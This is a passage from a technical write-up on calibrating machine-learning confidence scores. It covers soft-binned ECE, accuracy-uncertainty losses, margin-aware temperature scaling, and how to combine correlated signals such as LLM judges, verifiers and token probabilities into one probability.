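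The exact ECE values also deserve some caution. In a separate comparison of training rewards on 500 questions, the same paper reports a different ECE for the original model, 0.647, at the same accuracy of 24.5 percent, so the prompt, the label or the test questions must have differed. The share of stated confidences above 0.5 also fell from 88.5 to 69.4 percent, although dividing a confidence's log-odds by a temperature can't move it across 0.5. Guo and colleagues probably applied the temperature earlier, perhaps to the token probabilities from which the model produces the stated confidence.

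## Soft calibration objectives

Fitting a calibration map requires a formula and a loss, the number that fitting minimises. The maps in the previous section use different formulas, and most of them minimise log loss. A soft calibration objective is a different loss that can be used with various formulas, including a temperature, a Platt map or a larger model with many inputs.

ECE is hard to minimize directly with gradient descent, the method most fitting programs use. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps according to the slope of the loss, but ECE jumps whenever an answer moves from one bin to another. Suppose four answers have confidences 0.30, 0.49, 0.70 and 0.90, the second and fourth are right, and two bins meet at 0.5. ECE is 0.2025. Raising 0.49 to 0.51 moves the second answer into the upper bin and lowers ECE to 0.1025. The slope at 0.49 doesn't reflect this drop,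 because it depends only on the small change in the lower bin's mean confidence.

### Soft-binned ECE

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, remove the jump by letting every answer belong partly to every bin. If bin $j$ has its centre at $\xi_j$, an answer with confidence $p$ belongs to it to the degree

$$u_j(p)=\frac{e^{-(p-\xi_j)^2/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{-(p-\xi_m)^2/\tau}}.$$

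The memberships of one answer add up to 1, and the softness parameter $\tau$ controls how widely they spread. Each bin then has a fractional size, a mean confidence and a share of right answers:

$$S_j=\sum_i u_j(p_i),\qquad C_j=\frac{1}{S_j}\sum_i u_j(p_i)\,p_i,\qquad A_j=\frac{1}{S_j}\sum_i u_j(p_i)\,y_i$$

Soft-binned ECE puts these into the usual formula:

$$\text{SB-ECE}=\sum_j\frac{S_j}{N}\,|A_j-C_j|$$

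In the example, the two bins have their centres at 0.25 and 0.75, and membership in the upper bin simplifies to $\sigma((p-0.5)/\tau)$. With $\tau=0.1$, the four answers belong to the upper bin to the degrees 0.119, 0.475, 0.881 and 0.982. Its size is therefore 2.457, its mean confidence 0.720 and its share of right answers 0.593. The lower bin has a size of 1.543, a mean confidence of 0.403 and a share of 0.352. The weighted average of the two gaps is 0.0975. Moving the second answer across 0.5 now changes the result only slightly:

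| Bins | Second answer at 0.49 | Second answer at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.2025 | 0.1025 |
| Soft, τ = 0.01 | 0.1339 | 0.1025 |
| Soft, τ = 0.1 | 0.0975 | 0.1025 |

The first column also shows that soft bins can understate calibration error. With hard bins, the lower bin is underconfident and the upper one overconfident, and both errors add to the loss. At $\tau=0.1$, the bins overlap so much that these errors partly cancel. If $\tau$ is very large, every answer belongs equally to every bin, and the loss measures only the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy. If $\tau$ is close to zero, the bins are effectively hard again and the jump returns.

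Whether a given $\tau$ is large depends on the bin width $w$. For a confidence at the centre of a bin, membership in the next bin is $e^{-w^2/\tau}$ times membership in its own bin. With 15 bins, this ratio is 0.64 at $\tau=0.01$ and practically zero at $\tau=0.0001$. Changing the number of bins changes $w$, so $\tau$ has to be chosen again.

### Why soft-binned ECE needs a second loss

Soft-binned ECE, like ordinary ECE, is zero when a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. All the answers then have the same bin memberships, so the accuracy in every bin equals the overall accuracy and therefore matches the confidence.

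A single temperature usually can't reach this solution, but a more flexible map can. A Platt map does so with a slope of zero and a suitable intercept. In the 100-answer example, the constant 0.68 and the separate confidences 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 both have a soft-binned ECE of exactly zero, so gradient descent has no reason to prefer the more informative forecast. Log loss does distinguish them, at 0.627 for the constant and 0.591 for the separate confidences. The usual remedy is to minimise a sum:

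$$L=\text{log loss}+\gamma\cdot\text{SB-ECE}$$

The Brier score can replace log loss. UniCR, a method for combining signals from a language model, also has a calibration term in its loss.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough map, the extra term would not change the fit, because the true probability of correctness given the signals minimises both parts of the sum. If the map is too rigid to follow that probability, the term changes which errors remain after fitting. With few labelled answers, the term may cause the map to fit noise.

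### The accuracy-uncertainty objective

The second objective from Karandikar and colleagues adapts an earlier loss by Krishnan and Tickoo. It sorts predictions by whether they are right (R) or wrong (W) and by whether the model is certain (C) or uncertain (U):

$$L=\ln\left(1+\frac{n_{RU}+n_{WC}}{n_{RC}+n_{WU}}\right)$$

The loss is low when right predictions are certain and wrong ones uncertain. The original version measured uncertainty by entropy, with a hard threshold, and multiplied each wrong prediction's contribution by one minus its confidence. Training could therefore reduce $n_{WC}$ by making the model even more confident in its mistakes. Karandikar and colleagues dropped the confidence factors and replaced the threshold $\theta$ with a gradual one:

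$$t(h)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy of the class probabilities divided by its maximum, $\ln K$. A prediction at the threshold counts as half uncertain. (Each count also includes a factor that grows or shrinks with the entropy itself.)

This loss rewards a model for separating right from wrong predictions, but it does not measure calibration. Suppose a model has no basis for distinguishing between ten predictions, so it gives them all the same confidence, and seven are right. The calibrated confidence is 0.7, but the loss is lowest at a confidence of 1, because raising confidence lowers the loss on seven predictions and raises it on only three. This loss therefore needs to be combined with log loss or something similar.

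The soft accuracy-versus-uncertainty (AvUC) loss is an awkward choice for a combiner, a small model that turns several signals into one probability of correctness. The loss measures certainty by entropy, and the entropy of a right-or-wrong forecast is the same at 0.1 as at 0.9. A combiner that sensibly gave a wrong answer a confidence of 0.1 would therefore be penalized as certain and wrong. Soft-binned ECE doesn't have this problem.

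### Training a network or fitting a temperature

Karandikar and colleagues tested the objectives on image classifiers in two ways, first by training the whole network on an ordinary loss plus a soft objective, and second by post-hoc calibration. The table gives results on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Focal loss is a variant of log loss that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well.

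| Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 78.7% | 0.0910 | 0.0536 |
| Focal loss | 78.3% | 0.0466 | 0.0647 |
| Focal loss and soft-binned ECE | 78.6% | 0.0230 | 0.0516 |
| Focal loss and accuracy-uncertainty | 78.1% | 0.0157 | 0.0415 |

ECE here is the square root of the average squared gap, so it tends to be higher than ordinary ECE. The paper's headline figure, an 82 percent reduction in ECE, compares the first row with the last. More than half of that reduction comes from replacing log loss with focal loss. On ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, adding the accuracy-uncertainty objective to log loss lowered ECE from 0.0381 to 0.0226. Temperature scaling of the original network did slightly better, at 0.0217, without retraining.

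In the second kind of test, the network stayed fixed and only the temperature changed. These are the results for networks trained on log loss:

| Dataset | ECE, uncalibrated | Temperature fitted by log loss | Temperature fitted by soft-binned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0559 | 0.0195 | 0.0116 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0910 | 0.0536 | 0.0469 |
| ImageNet | 0.0381 | 0.0217 | 0.0332 |

Karandikar and colleagues conclude that the soft-binned objective consistently beats log loss for this purpose. It did so in about four fifths of the 42 combinations of dataset and training loss they tried, but in only two of the six on ImageNet. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) also found log loss better on ImageNet in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*. With the same type of network, ResNet-50, they got an ECE of 0.0204 from log loss and 0.0316 from soft-binned ECE. Minimising soft-binned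 ECE can lead to a higher ECE because overlapping bins can hide errors that separate bins would count.

### Margin-aware temperature scaling

Guo, Tao and colleagues argue that minimizing log loss can make calibration worse. They trained a small network to choose a separate temperature for each image and tracked log loss and ECE over 80 passes through the data. Log loss fell throughout, but ECE began to rise after pass 30. By the end, log loss was 15 percent lower than at pass 30 and ECE was 8 percent higher.

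The small network has 49 parameters and one input, the margin, which is the gap between the two highest raw scores. The margin equals $\ln(q_1/q_2)$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest option probabilities. Beta calibration gives the same confidence for the option probabilities (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16), but their margins are 0.04 and 1.08.

Its usual loss is a smoothed soft-binned ECE, which replaces each absolute gap $|x|$ with $\sqrt{x^2+\delta^2}$, where $\delta=0.001$, to remove the sharp corner at zero. Guo, Tao and colleagues then kept the map fixed and varied the loss. The table gives ECE on ImageNet for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer.

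| Loss | ResNet-50, one temperature | ResNet-50, by margin | ViT-B/16, one temperature | ViT-B/16, by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.0204 | 0.0093 | 0.0373 | 0.0362 |
| Brier score | 0.0231 | 0.0138 | 0.0311 | 0.0080 |
| Soft-binned ECE | 0.0316 | 0.0065 | 0.0310 | 0.0089 |
| Smoothed soft-binned ECE | 0.0212 | 0.0052 | 0.0308 | 0.0048 |

With a single temperature, the smoothed loss was no better than log loss on ResNet-50 and only modestly better on ViT-B/16. It helped much more with a more flexible map. However, most of the gain on ViT-B/16 did not require a binned loss, since minimizing the Brier score reduced ECE from 0.0362 to 0.0080. The comparison also favours binned losses, because the loss and the final ECE both use 15 bins.

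The paper supports its loss with a theorem that bounds a smooth measure of calibration error. The bound is loose because it uses the distance between individual labels and confidences, which averages about 0.42 even for perfectly calibrated predictions at 0.7. A low bound therefore requires predictions that are both calibrated and nearly certain. The loss in the experiments compares bin averages instead, and extending the theorem to that loss requires further assumptions about the predictions within each bin.

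In another experiment, Guo, Tao and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed the input. On ResNet-50, ECE was 0.0052 with the margin, 0.0097 with the top confidence and 0.0087 with all the raw scores. The margin can be computed from the raw scores, so missing information can't explain why using all of them gave a worse result than the margin alone. The researchers attribute the difference to noise from the extra inputs when labelled data are limited. Extra inputs could also hurt a combiner that has many signals and a small calibration set.

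For open-ended answers from a language model, the margin would add no information to a single confidence $p$. The only outcomes are "right" and "wrong", so the margin equals $|\ln(p/(1-p))|$, which can be computed from $p$.

### Overfitting to the bins

A binned loss compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose one bin contains 50 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 80 percent are right, and 50 with confidence 0.8, of which 60 percent are right. Both averages are 0.7, so the gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.7 gives a gap of 0.2 in each half. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, call this overfitting to the binning scheme. Log loss and the Brier score are less prone to it because they compare each answer's confidence with that answer's label.

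In Huang and colleagues' experiment, directly minimising ECE lowered it on the answers used for fitting but not on the test set. This is good evidence against training on hard-binned ECE, but it doesn't show that soft bins fail in the same way. They object to soft bins because the theory offers no clear guarantee and the choice of membership function can greatly affect the results. They also criticise log loss and the Brier score for overfitting and propose their own loss, so their paper doesn't support returning to log loss.

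Small calibration sets make the problem worse, because the fraction of correct answers in a small bin is a noisy estimate, and matching it closely means fitting the noise. A combiner with a dozen weights can fit more of this noise than a single temperature, which has little freedom to do so.

The soft objectives also have settings that must be chosen using data. *ESD* (2023), which proposes an alternative without these settings, lists the number of bins and the softness for soft-binned ECE, and the entropy threshold and the softness for the accuracy-uncertainty loss. The weight $\gamma$ must also be chosen. Choosing these settings by ECE on the same bins would repeat the problem, so using held-out log loss or Brier score is safer.

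*Meta-Calibration* (2021) reports that its differentiable version of ECE follows ordinary ECE more closely than the soft-binned version does. Part of its advantage is that gradients can also pass through the accuracy term, which is useful while a network is still learning which class to choose. This part of the advantage doesn't apply to post-hoc calibration, where the answers and their labels are already fixed.

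### What evidence the loss can use

Soft-binned ECE and log loss depend only on the final probabilities and the labels. They place no restriction on where the probabilities come from. Suppose a combiner computes $p_i=\sigma(\sum_k w_k z_{ik}+b)$, where $z_{ik}$ is signal $k$ for answer $i$. The slope of the loss with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}\;p_i(1-p_i)\,z_{ik}.$$

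The signals enter the slope directly only through $z_{ik}$, which can be a token probability, a verifier's score, a test result or retrieval support. Soft-binned ECE can therefore train a combiner on evidence that Dirichlet calibration cannot use. But if $z$ contains only the model's own scores, changing the loss cannot add outside evidence.

Even when a combiner can use a signal, soft-binned ECE may not reward it for doing so. In the earlier document search example, a combiner that ignores the documents can give all 50 answers in the top group a confidence of 0.8, while one that uses them can give 0.9 to the supported answers and 0.4 to the rest. Soft-binned ECE is zero in both cases, but using the documents lowers log loss on these answers from 0.500 to 0.395.

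## Combining several signals into one probability

A combiner's benefit is easiest to see when the first signal is already perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 100 answers, and 80 of them are right. A verifier then checks all 100.

| Verifier's verdict | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70 | 66 | 0.943 |
| Fail | 30 | 14 | 0.467 |
| All answers | 100 | 80 | 0.800 |

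With a confidence of 0.8 for every answer, the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. If the combiner gives 0.943 to the answers that pass and 0.467 to those that fail, the score falls to

$$0.7\times0.943\times0.057+0.3\times0.467\times0.533=0.112.$$

ECE is zero before and after the check, because every group's confidence equals its share of right answers. AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.81. A system that shows only answers with confidence of at least 0.9 would show none before the check and 70 after it, of which four are wrong.

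The drop of 0.048 in the Brier score equals the average squared change in confidence, 0.7 × 0.143² + 0.3 × 0.333². A signal therefore helps only to the extent that it changes the probability. A verifier that passed all 100 answers would be right 80 percent of the time, but it wouldn't improve the score because it wouldn't change the confidence in any answer.

An ideal combiner is calibrated whichever signals it has, even if it has none and always returns the average accuracy. Adding informative signals lowers its refinement error. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) argues that adding such signals can strictly improve calibration, which isn't quite the right description of the benefit.

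### Adding log-odds

Bayes' rule shows how far a signal $s$ should move the probability:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{right})}{P(s\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. In the example, 66 of the 80 right answers pass and 4 of the 20 wrong ones do, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.825/0.2 = 4.125, whose logarithm is 1.42. The confidence of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39. Adding the two gives log-odds of 2.80, which is a probability of 0.943. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.219, whose logarithm is −1.52, which brings the log-odds to −0.13 and the probability to 0.467.

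Let $\pi$ be the average accuracy and $p_i$ the calibrated probability from signal $i$ alone. If the signals are independent given correctness, their contributions add up:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{right}\mid s_1,\dots,s_k)=\operatorname{logit}\pi+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(\operatorname{logit}p_i-\operatorname{logit}\pi\bigr)$$

Independence given correctness means that among the right answers, knowing one signal doesn't help predict another, and the same holds among the wrong answers.

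Suppose two signals each give a probability of 0.8 and average accuracy, $\pi$, is 0.5. Each signal multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The result depends heavily on average accuracy. If 80 percent of all answers are right, a signal of 0.8 adds no information, and two of them still give 0.8. If only 30 percent are right, two signals of 0.8 give 0.97. A program that adds the log-odds and leaves out $\pi$ would return 0.94 in all three cases.

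Speaker recognition and other biometric systems used this approach long before language models. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (2022) uses logistic regression to turn the score from each biometric source into a log-likelihood ratio, then adds the results. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) also uses logistic regression, but fits weights for all the scores together, and notes that with only one score the procedure reduces to calibration. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) applies the same idea to authorship. Unweighted addition is riskier for a language model's signals, because token probability, stated confidence and self-consistency all come from the same network.

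### Signals that repeat each other

If one of the two signals merely copies the other, the answer is 0.8, not 0.94. Most real pairs fall somewhere between copies and independent signals, and a simple statistical model shows what the weights should be. Assume that average accuracy is 0.5, the two signals are equally informative, and their log-odds follow normal distributions with the same spread among right answers as among wrong ones. If the correlation within each group is $\rho$, the best combination is

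$$\operatorname{logit}p=\frac{\operatorname{logit}p_1+\operatorname{logit}p_2}{1+\rho}.$$

| Correlation given correctness | Weight on each signal | Probability when both say 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 1 (copies) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Logistic regression learns these weights from labelled answers, so there is no need to estimate $\rho$ first. Any estimate of $\rho$ should treat right and wrong answers separately, because two signals that both track correctness are correlated overall even if they are independent within each group. For example, two such signals that each give a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2 agree on 68 percent of answers and have an overall correlation of 0.36.

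With $k$ equally informative signals that all have the same correlation, the weights add up to

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

This is also a standard formula for the number of independent judges to which a correlated panel is equivalent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to language models that chose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which makes the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. If ten signals each said 0.8 at an average accuracy of 0.5, adding their log-odds would give odds of about a million to one. A total weight of 3.5 gives a probability of 0.992. (This is only an illustration. Hossain and colleagues measured correlations between right-or-wrong votes, and they warn that the 3.5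 doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.)

Better judges made less independent errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs in RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also reports that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

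The errors of the strongest models were nearly uncorrelated with those of the small open-weight ones, with a correlation of 0.07 on RewardBench. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote of all 11 was right on 91.5 percent of pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. This is probably because a majority vote gives a judge with 66 percent accuracy the same weight as one with 92 percent. A combiner with fitted weights can use the weaker judges without giving them equal influence.

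Fitted weights can also be negative. Suppose two signals have a correlation of 0.8 given correctness, and one separates right from wrong answers 1.5 times as well as the other, measured in standard deviations. In the same normal model, the best weights are 1.30 for the stronger signal and −0.56 for the weaker. Subtracting part of the weaker signal cancels some of the error the two share, for example when both come from judges that overrate long answers. But a small calibration set can produce a negative weight by chance, so it is sensible to allow negative weights only when there are enough labels to confirm them.

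### Why an average of calibrated signals is underconfident

A plain average of probabilities never becomes more certain than its most certain input, however many signals agree. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two have positive weight.

For two forecasts of a right-or-wrong outcome $y$, the proof takes a few lines. Let $m=wp_1+(1-w)p_2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. If a forecast $p$ is calibrated, the average outcome at each value of $p$ equals $p$, so $\operatorname{Cov}(p,y)=\operatorname{Var}(p)$. Therefore

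$$\operatorname{Cov}(m,y)=w\operatorname{Var}(p_1)+(1-w)\operatorname{Var}(p_2).$$

The variance of the average is smaller:

$$\operatorname{Var}(m)=w\operatorname{Var}(p_1)+(1-w)\operatorname{Var}(p_2)-w(1-w)\operatorname{Var}(p_1-p_2)$$

If the average $m$ of two calibrated forecasts $p_1$ and $p_2$ were itself calibrated, its covariance with correctness, $\operatorname{Cov}(m,y)$, would equal $\operatorname{Var}(m)$. This is possible only if $p_1-p_2$ is constant. Calibrated forecasts have the same mean, so the constant would be zero and the forecasts would be identical. When the forecasts differ, $\operatorname{Cov}(m,y)$ is larger than $\operatorname{Var}(m)$, so the share of right answers varies more than $m$ does, and $m$ stays too close to the overall accuracy.

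Two independent signals that each say 0.8 or 0.2, with an average accuracy of 0.5, show how large the error can be:

| Signals | Share of answers | Average | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| They disagree | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both say 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Each signal alone has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.160. Averaging them raises ECE to 0.096 but lowers the Brier score to 0.131. Someone who looked only at ECE would reject the average, even though it is a better forecast than either signal. Adding the two signals' log-odds instead gives an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.118.

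Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average with a curve:

$$p=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Bigl(\sum_i w_ip_i\Bigr)$$

Here $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ leaves the average unchanged, and larger equal values push it away from 0.5. In the example, $\alpha=\beta=3$ turns 0.80 into 0.942 and 0.20 into 0.058, almost exactly the true shares. We can fit the weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together by minimising log loss. (This is a different map from beta calibration.)

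A calibration curve can correct the average of several signals, but it can't recover information lost in averaging. Signals of 0.99 and 0.41 have the same average as two signals of 0.70, so both pairs get the same output. If the signals are independent and average accuracy is 0.5, the correct combined probabilities are 0.99 and 0.84, respectively.

Averages often do better in practice than the theorem suggests. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) explains that real forecasts tend to be overconfident and that averaging reduces this. Suppose the two signals in the table had values of 0.94 and 0.06 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, with the same answers right. Each would be badly overconfident, but their average would be perfectly calibrated. Calibrating each signal before averaging would then raise ECE from zero to 0.096. A low ECE for averaged raw scores can therefore be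 a coincidence that disappears when someone adds or calibrates a signal. Any averaging method needs a calibration map after the averaging step, regardless of what was done before it.

### Putting the signals on comparable scales

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs on the log-odds scale, so signals that are probabilities should be converted to log-odds first. Other kinds of signals need to be handled differently.

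| Signal | Input to the combiner |
|---|---|
| Token probability, self-check, stated confidence | Log-odds, with a cap such as 0.01 and 0.99 |
| Self-consistency, $n$ of $K$ answers agree | $\ln\frac{n+0.5}{K-n+0.5}$ |
| Reward score, semantic entropy | The score itself |
| Unit test or verifier verdict | 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure |
| Retrieval support and conflict | Log-odds, as two separate inputs |

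The extra 0.5 in the self-consistency formula keeps the value finite when all the samples agree. The value is 1.85 when nine of ten answers match and 3.04 when all ten match, a difference of about 1.2. In the method by Yeh and colleagues, the same difference is about 14.

All the signals must refer to the same event. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, had a model mark students' answers as right or wrong and collected its confidence in each mark. Their combiner predicts whether the student's answer is right, so a confidence of 0.9 in the mark "wrong" becomes an input of 0.1.

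The next step is to subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both calculated only from the answers used to fit the combiner. The fit penalises large weights, so without this rescaling, a signal whose values vary over a narrow range would need a larger weight, and incur a larger penalty, than an equally useful signal with a wide range.

Facts about the question or the search can also be inputs, even though they aren't evidence for the answer. BOSARIS accepts such "quality measures" alongside the scores. For a language model, these might include the answer's length and the number of passages retrieved.

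### Missing values

Signals are often missing, as most of the stated confidences were in Ding's mathematics test. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, all ten judges gave a usable vote on 1,133 of 1,195 RewardBench pairs but only 635 of 800 pairs from a safety dataset. Dropping every pair with a missing vote would have discarded a fifth of the safety dataset, probably including many of its hardest cases, and left the combiner with no rule for handling missing votes later.

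A common solution gives each signal a marker $m_k$, which is 1 if the signal is missing and 0 otherwise:

$$\operatorname{logit}p=b+\sum_k\bigl[(1-m_k)\,w_kz_k+m_kv_k\bigr]$$

Here $z_k$ is the rescaled signal and $w_k$ is its weight. If the signal is missing, the weight $v_k$ takes its place, and the data determine whether a missing value raises or lowers confidence. For example, if a system searches for documents only when the model seems unsure, a missing retrieval score suggests the answer is correct, so $v_k$ will be positive.

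The marker for a missing signal doesn't change the weights of the other signals, which sometimes need to change. For example, when two signals are copies of each other, each gets a weight of 0.5. If one is missing, the other keeps that weight, so a signal of 0.8 gives a combined probability of 0.67 instead of 0.8 (with an average accuracy of 0.5 and $v_k=0$). No value of $v_k$ can correct this for every score, because $v_k$ shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. Fitting a separate combiner is better when a pattern of missing signals is common, including when a provider stops returning token probabilities altogether.

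### Fitting, recalibrating and testing

Fitting the combiner, recalibrating it and testing it each require a separate set of labelled answers. With 1,000 questions, a reasonable split is 600, 200 and 200. All answers to the same question belong in the same set. Otherwise the combiner can do well on the test because it was fitted on other answers to the same questions.

On the first set, we choose the weights that minimise log loss plus a penalty:

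$$L=\text{log loss}+\lambda\sum_k w_k^2$$

The penalty does not apply to the intercept $b$, so the average fitted confidence still equals the share of right answers in this set. The penalty is most useful when signals overlap. If two signals are identical, any pair of weights with the same sum gives the same predictions, and the penalty makes the two weights equal. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be for uncorrelated signals. A penalty on $|w_k|$ instead of $w_k^2$ sets some weights to exactly zero. That saves money if a dropped signal is expensive to compute, but when signals are nearly identical, which one keeps a nonzero weight is almost arbitrary.

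Cross-validation within the first set determines $\lambda$ by repeatedly fitting the combiner on most of the answers and scoring it on the rest. The score should be log loss or the Brier score, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers. Halving every weight leaves that order unchanged, so AUROC can't detect a penalty that has made all the confidences too moderate. Mbacke and colleagues used AUROC, but they then fitted a temperature on held-out data, which can undo much of this shrinkage.

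The second set is used for that recalibration. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, usually needs it. Logistic regression tuned on log loss often doesn't, and in that case a calibration map mostly adds noise, so the second set is better used to fit the combiner. When labels are scarce, one set can serve both purposes through cross-fitting. The set is divided into five parts, each part is predicted by a combiner fitted on the other four, and the calibration map is fitted on those predictions. Cong and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation in this way to apply Platt scaling to a forest of 500 trees, with only about 456 labelled answers.

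The third set stays untouched until every choice is final. The fairest baseline for the combined probability is the best single signal, calibrated on the same data, since rescaling one signal may already provide most of the benefit. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) builds in this comparison by fitting a logistic regression on five signals, then replacing it with a single signal whenever that signal scores strictly better on the validation data. The paper describes the result as selection with logistic regression as a fallback, not as a true combination.

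### Choosing a combiner

The number of labelled answers limits the choice of method for combining signals. The counts below are rough guides for up to about ten signals and don't include the answers needed to calibrate each signal separately.

| Method | Fitted numbers for $k$ signals | Labelled answers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of probabilities | 0 | None | Underconfident if the signals are calibrated |
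| Weighted average | $k-1$ | 100 or more | Underconfident, with noisy weights |
| Adding log-odds | 0 | Enough to estimate average accuracy | Overconfident if the signals overlap |
| Average log-odds, rescaled | 2 | About 100 | Treats strong and weak signals alike |
| Logistic regression | $k+1$ | Several hundred | Misses interactions between signals |
| Random forest or small neural network | Hundreds or more | Thousands | Overfits, usually needs recalibration |

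Simple methods often do as well as more complex ones, or better. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research, mostly on forecasts of quantities, and finds that equal weights often do better than weights that should be superior in theory. The reason is that the best weights may reduce error only slightly, and mistakes in estimating them can increase it by more. For example, if two unbiased, independent forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4 percent more. If noise in a small sample reverses the best weights, the variance is 0.700. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose between majority voting and more elaborate rules, and it chose majority voting on each of eight factuality datasets.

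This evidence doesn't justify averaging a language model's raw signals, because a reward score and a token probability don't share a unit the way forecasts of the same quantity do. The signals can also differ in quality by much more than a ratio of 1 to 1.5, and equal weights then lose a lot of accuracy.

For a small calibration set, a good compromise is to calibrate each signal, average the log-odds, then fit one scale factor and an intercept. If average accuracy is 0.5, a factor of 1 suits signals that are copies of each other, and a factor of $k$ suits $k$ independent signals. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* describes an estimator of this type for probability forecasts. On a real dataset, the factor with the best Brier score was between 1.161 and 3.921, so the forecasts shared some but not all of their information.

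Logistic regression assumes that a signal shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every answer. A calculator check violates this, because a pass is strong evidence on an arithmetic question and almost none on a history question. When one input is known to change the effect of another, adding their product as a further input can account for the interaction. Trees and neural networks can find interactions that nobody anticipated, but they can also fit noise more easily. With eight signals, a neural network with ten hidden units has 101 parameters, compared with nine for logistic regression. Mbacke and colleagues found that the better choice between logistic regression and random forests depended on the task. They also found that adding a long numerical representation of each question brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because so many inputs need more training data.

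*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that average measures of independence can miss a signal that matters only for a small group of questions. Suppose a check shows whether each of 50 answers out of 1,000 is correct but gives no information about the rest, and that without the check those 50 would each have a calibrated confidence of 0.5. The check's overall correlation with correctness is low, but it removes a squared error of 0.25 from each of the 50 answers, which lowers the Brier score over all 1,000 by 0.0125. The combiner can use this only if its inputs indicate when the check applies.

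### Keeping the label out of the signals

A unit test or entailment score that defines the label cannot also count as independent evidence. If a code fix is labelled correct when it passes the developers' tests, and the combiner receives the result of those same tests, that signal predicts the label perfectly. Without a penalty on the weights, logistic regression then increases the signal's weight without limit, and every fix that passes gets a confidence near 1. ECE, Brier score and AUROC all look ideal. But on the weakly tested tasks that UTBoost examined, 15.7 percent of the fixes that passed were wrong, so a calibrated confidence would have been about 0.84.

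Partial overlap between the tests used for the signal and the label causes a milder version of the same problem. If the label requires passing ten tests and the signal uses three of them, a fix that fails any of those three is wrong by definition. Test results are legitimate evidence if the label comes from a separate set of tests or from people reviewing the fixes.

Two entailment scores from the same model aren't fully independent, even when they use different documents. If the model tends to overlook the word "not", it will do so both when it compares an answer with the reference and when it compares the answer with a retrieved passage. Judge models can also share errors, even when they come from different companies. The errors of GPT, Claude and Grok have a correlation of 0.56, so a Claude judge would look better than it is if a GPT judge supplied the labels. People can check a sample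 of the labels by hand to see how much of the apparent gain is real.

A signal built from past answers can also carry labels into the combiner's inputs. For each new question, Mbacke and colleagues look up the 20 most similar questions in a reference set and use the share that the model answered correctly. They keep the reference set separate from the answers on which they fit the combiner. Otherwise an answer could be its own nearest neighbour, and the combiner would learn to rely on a signal that contains the label. Cong and colleagues instead grouped similar student answers, measured how mixed the labels were in each group, and fitted their forest on the same answers, so each answer's label contributed slightly to one of its own inputs. The test answers were separate, so this didn't inflate the reported results directly, but the forest may have learned to rely too much on that input.

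## Testing whether calibration error has fallen
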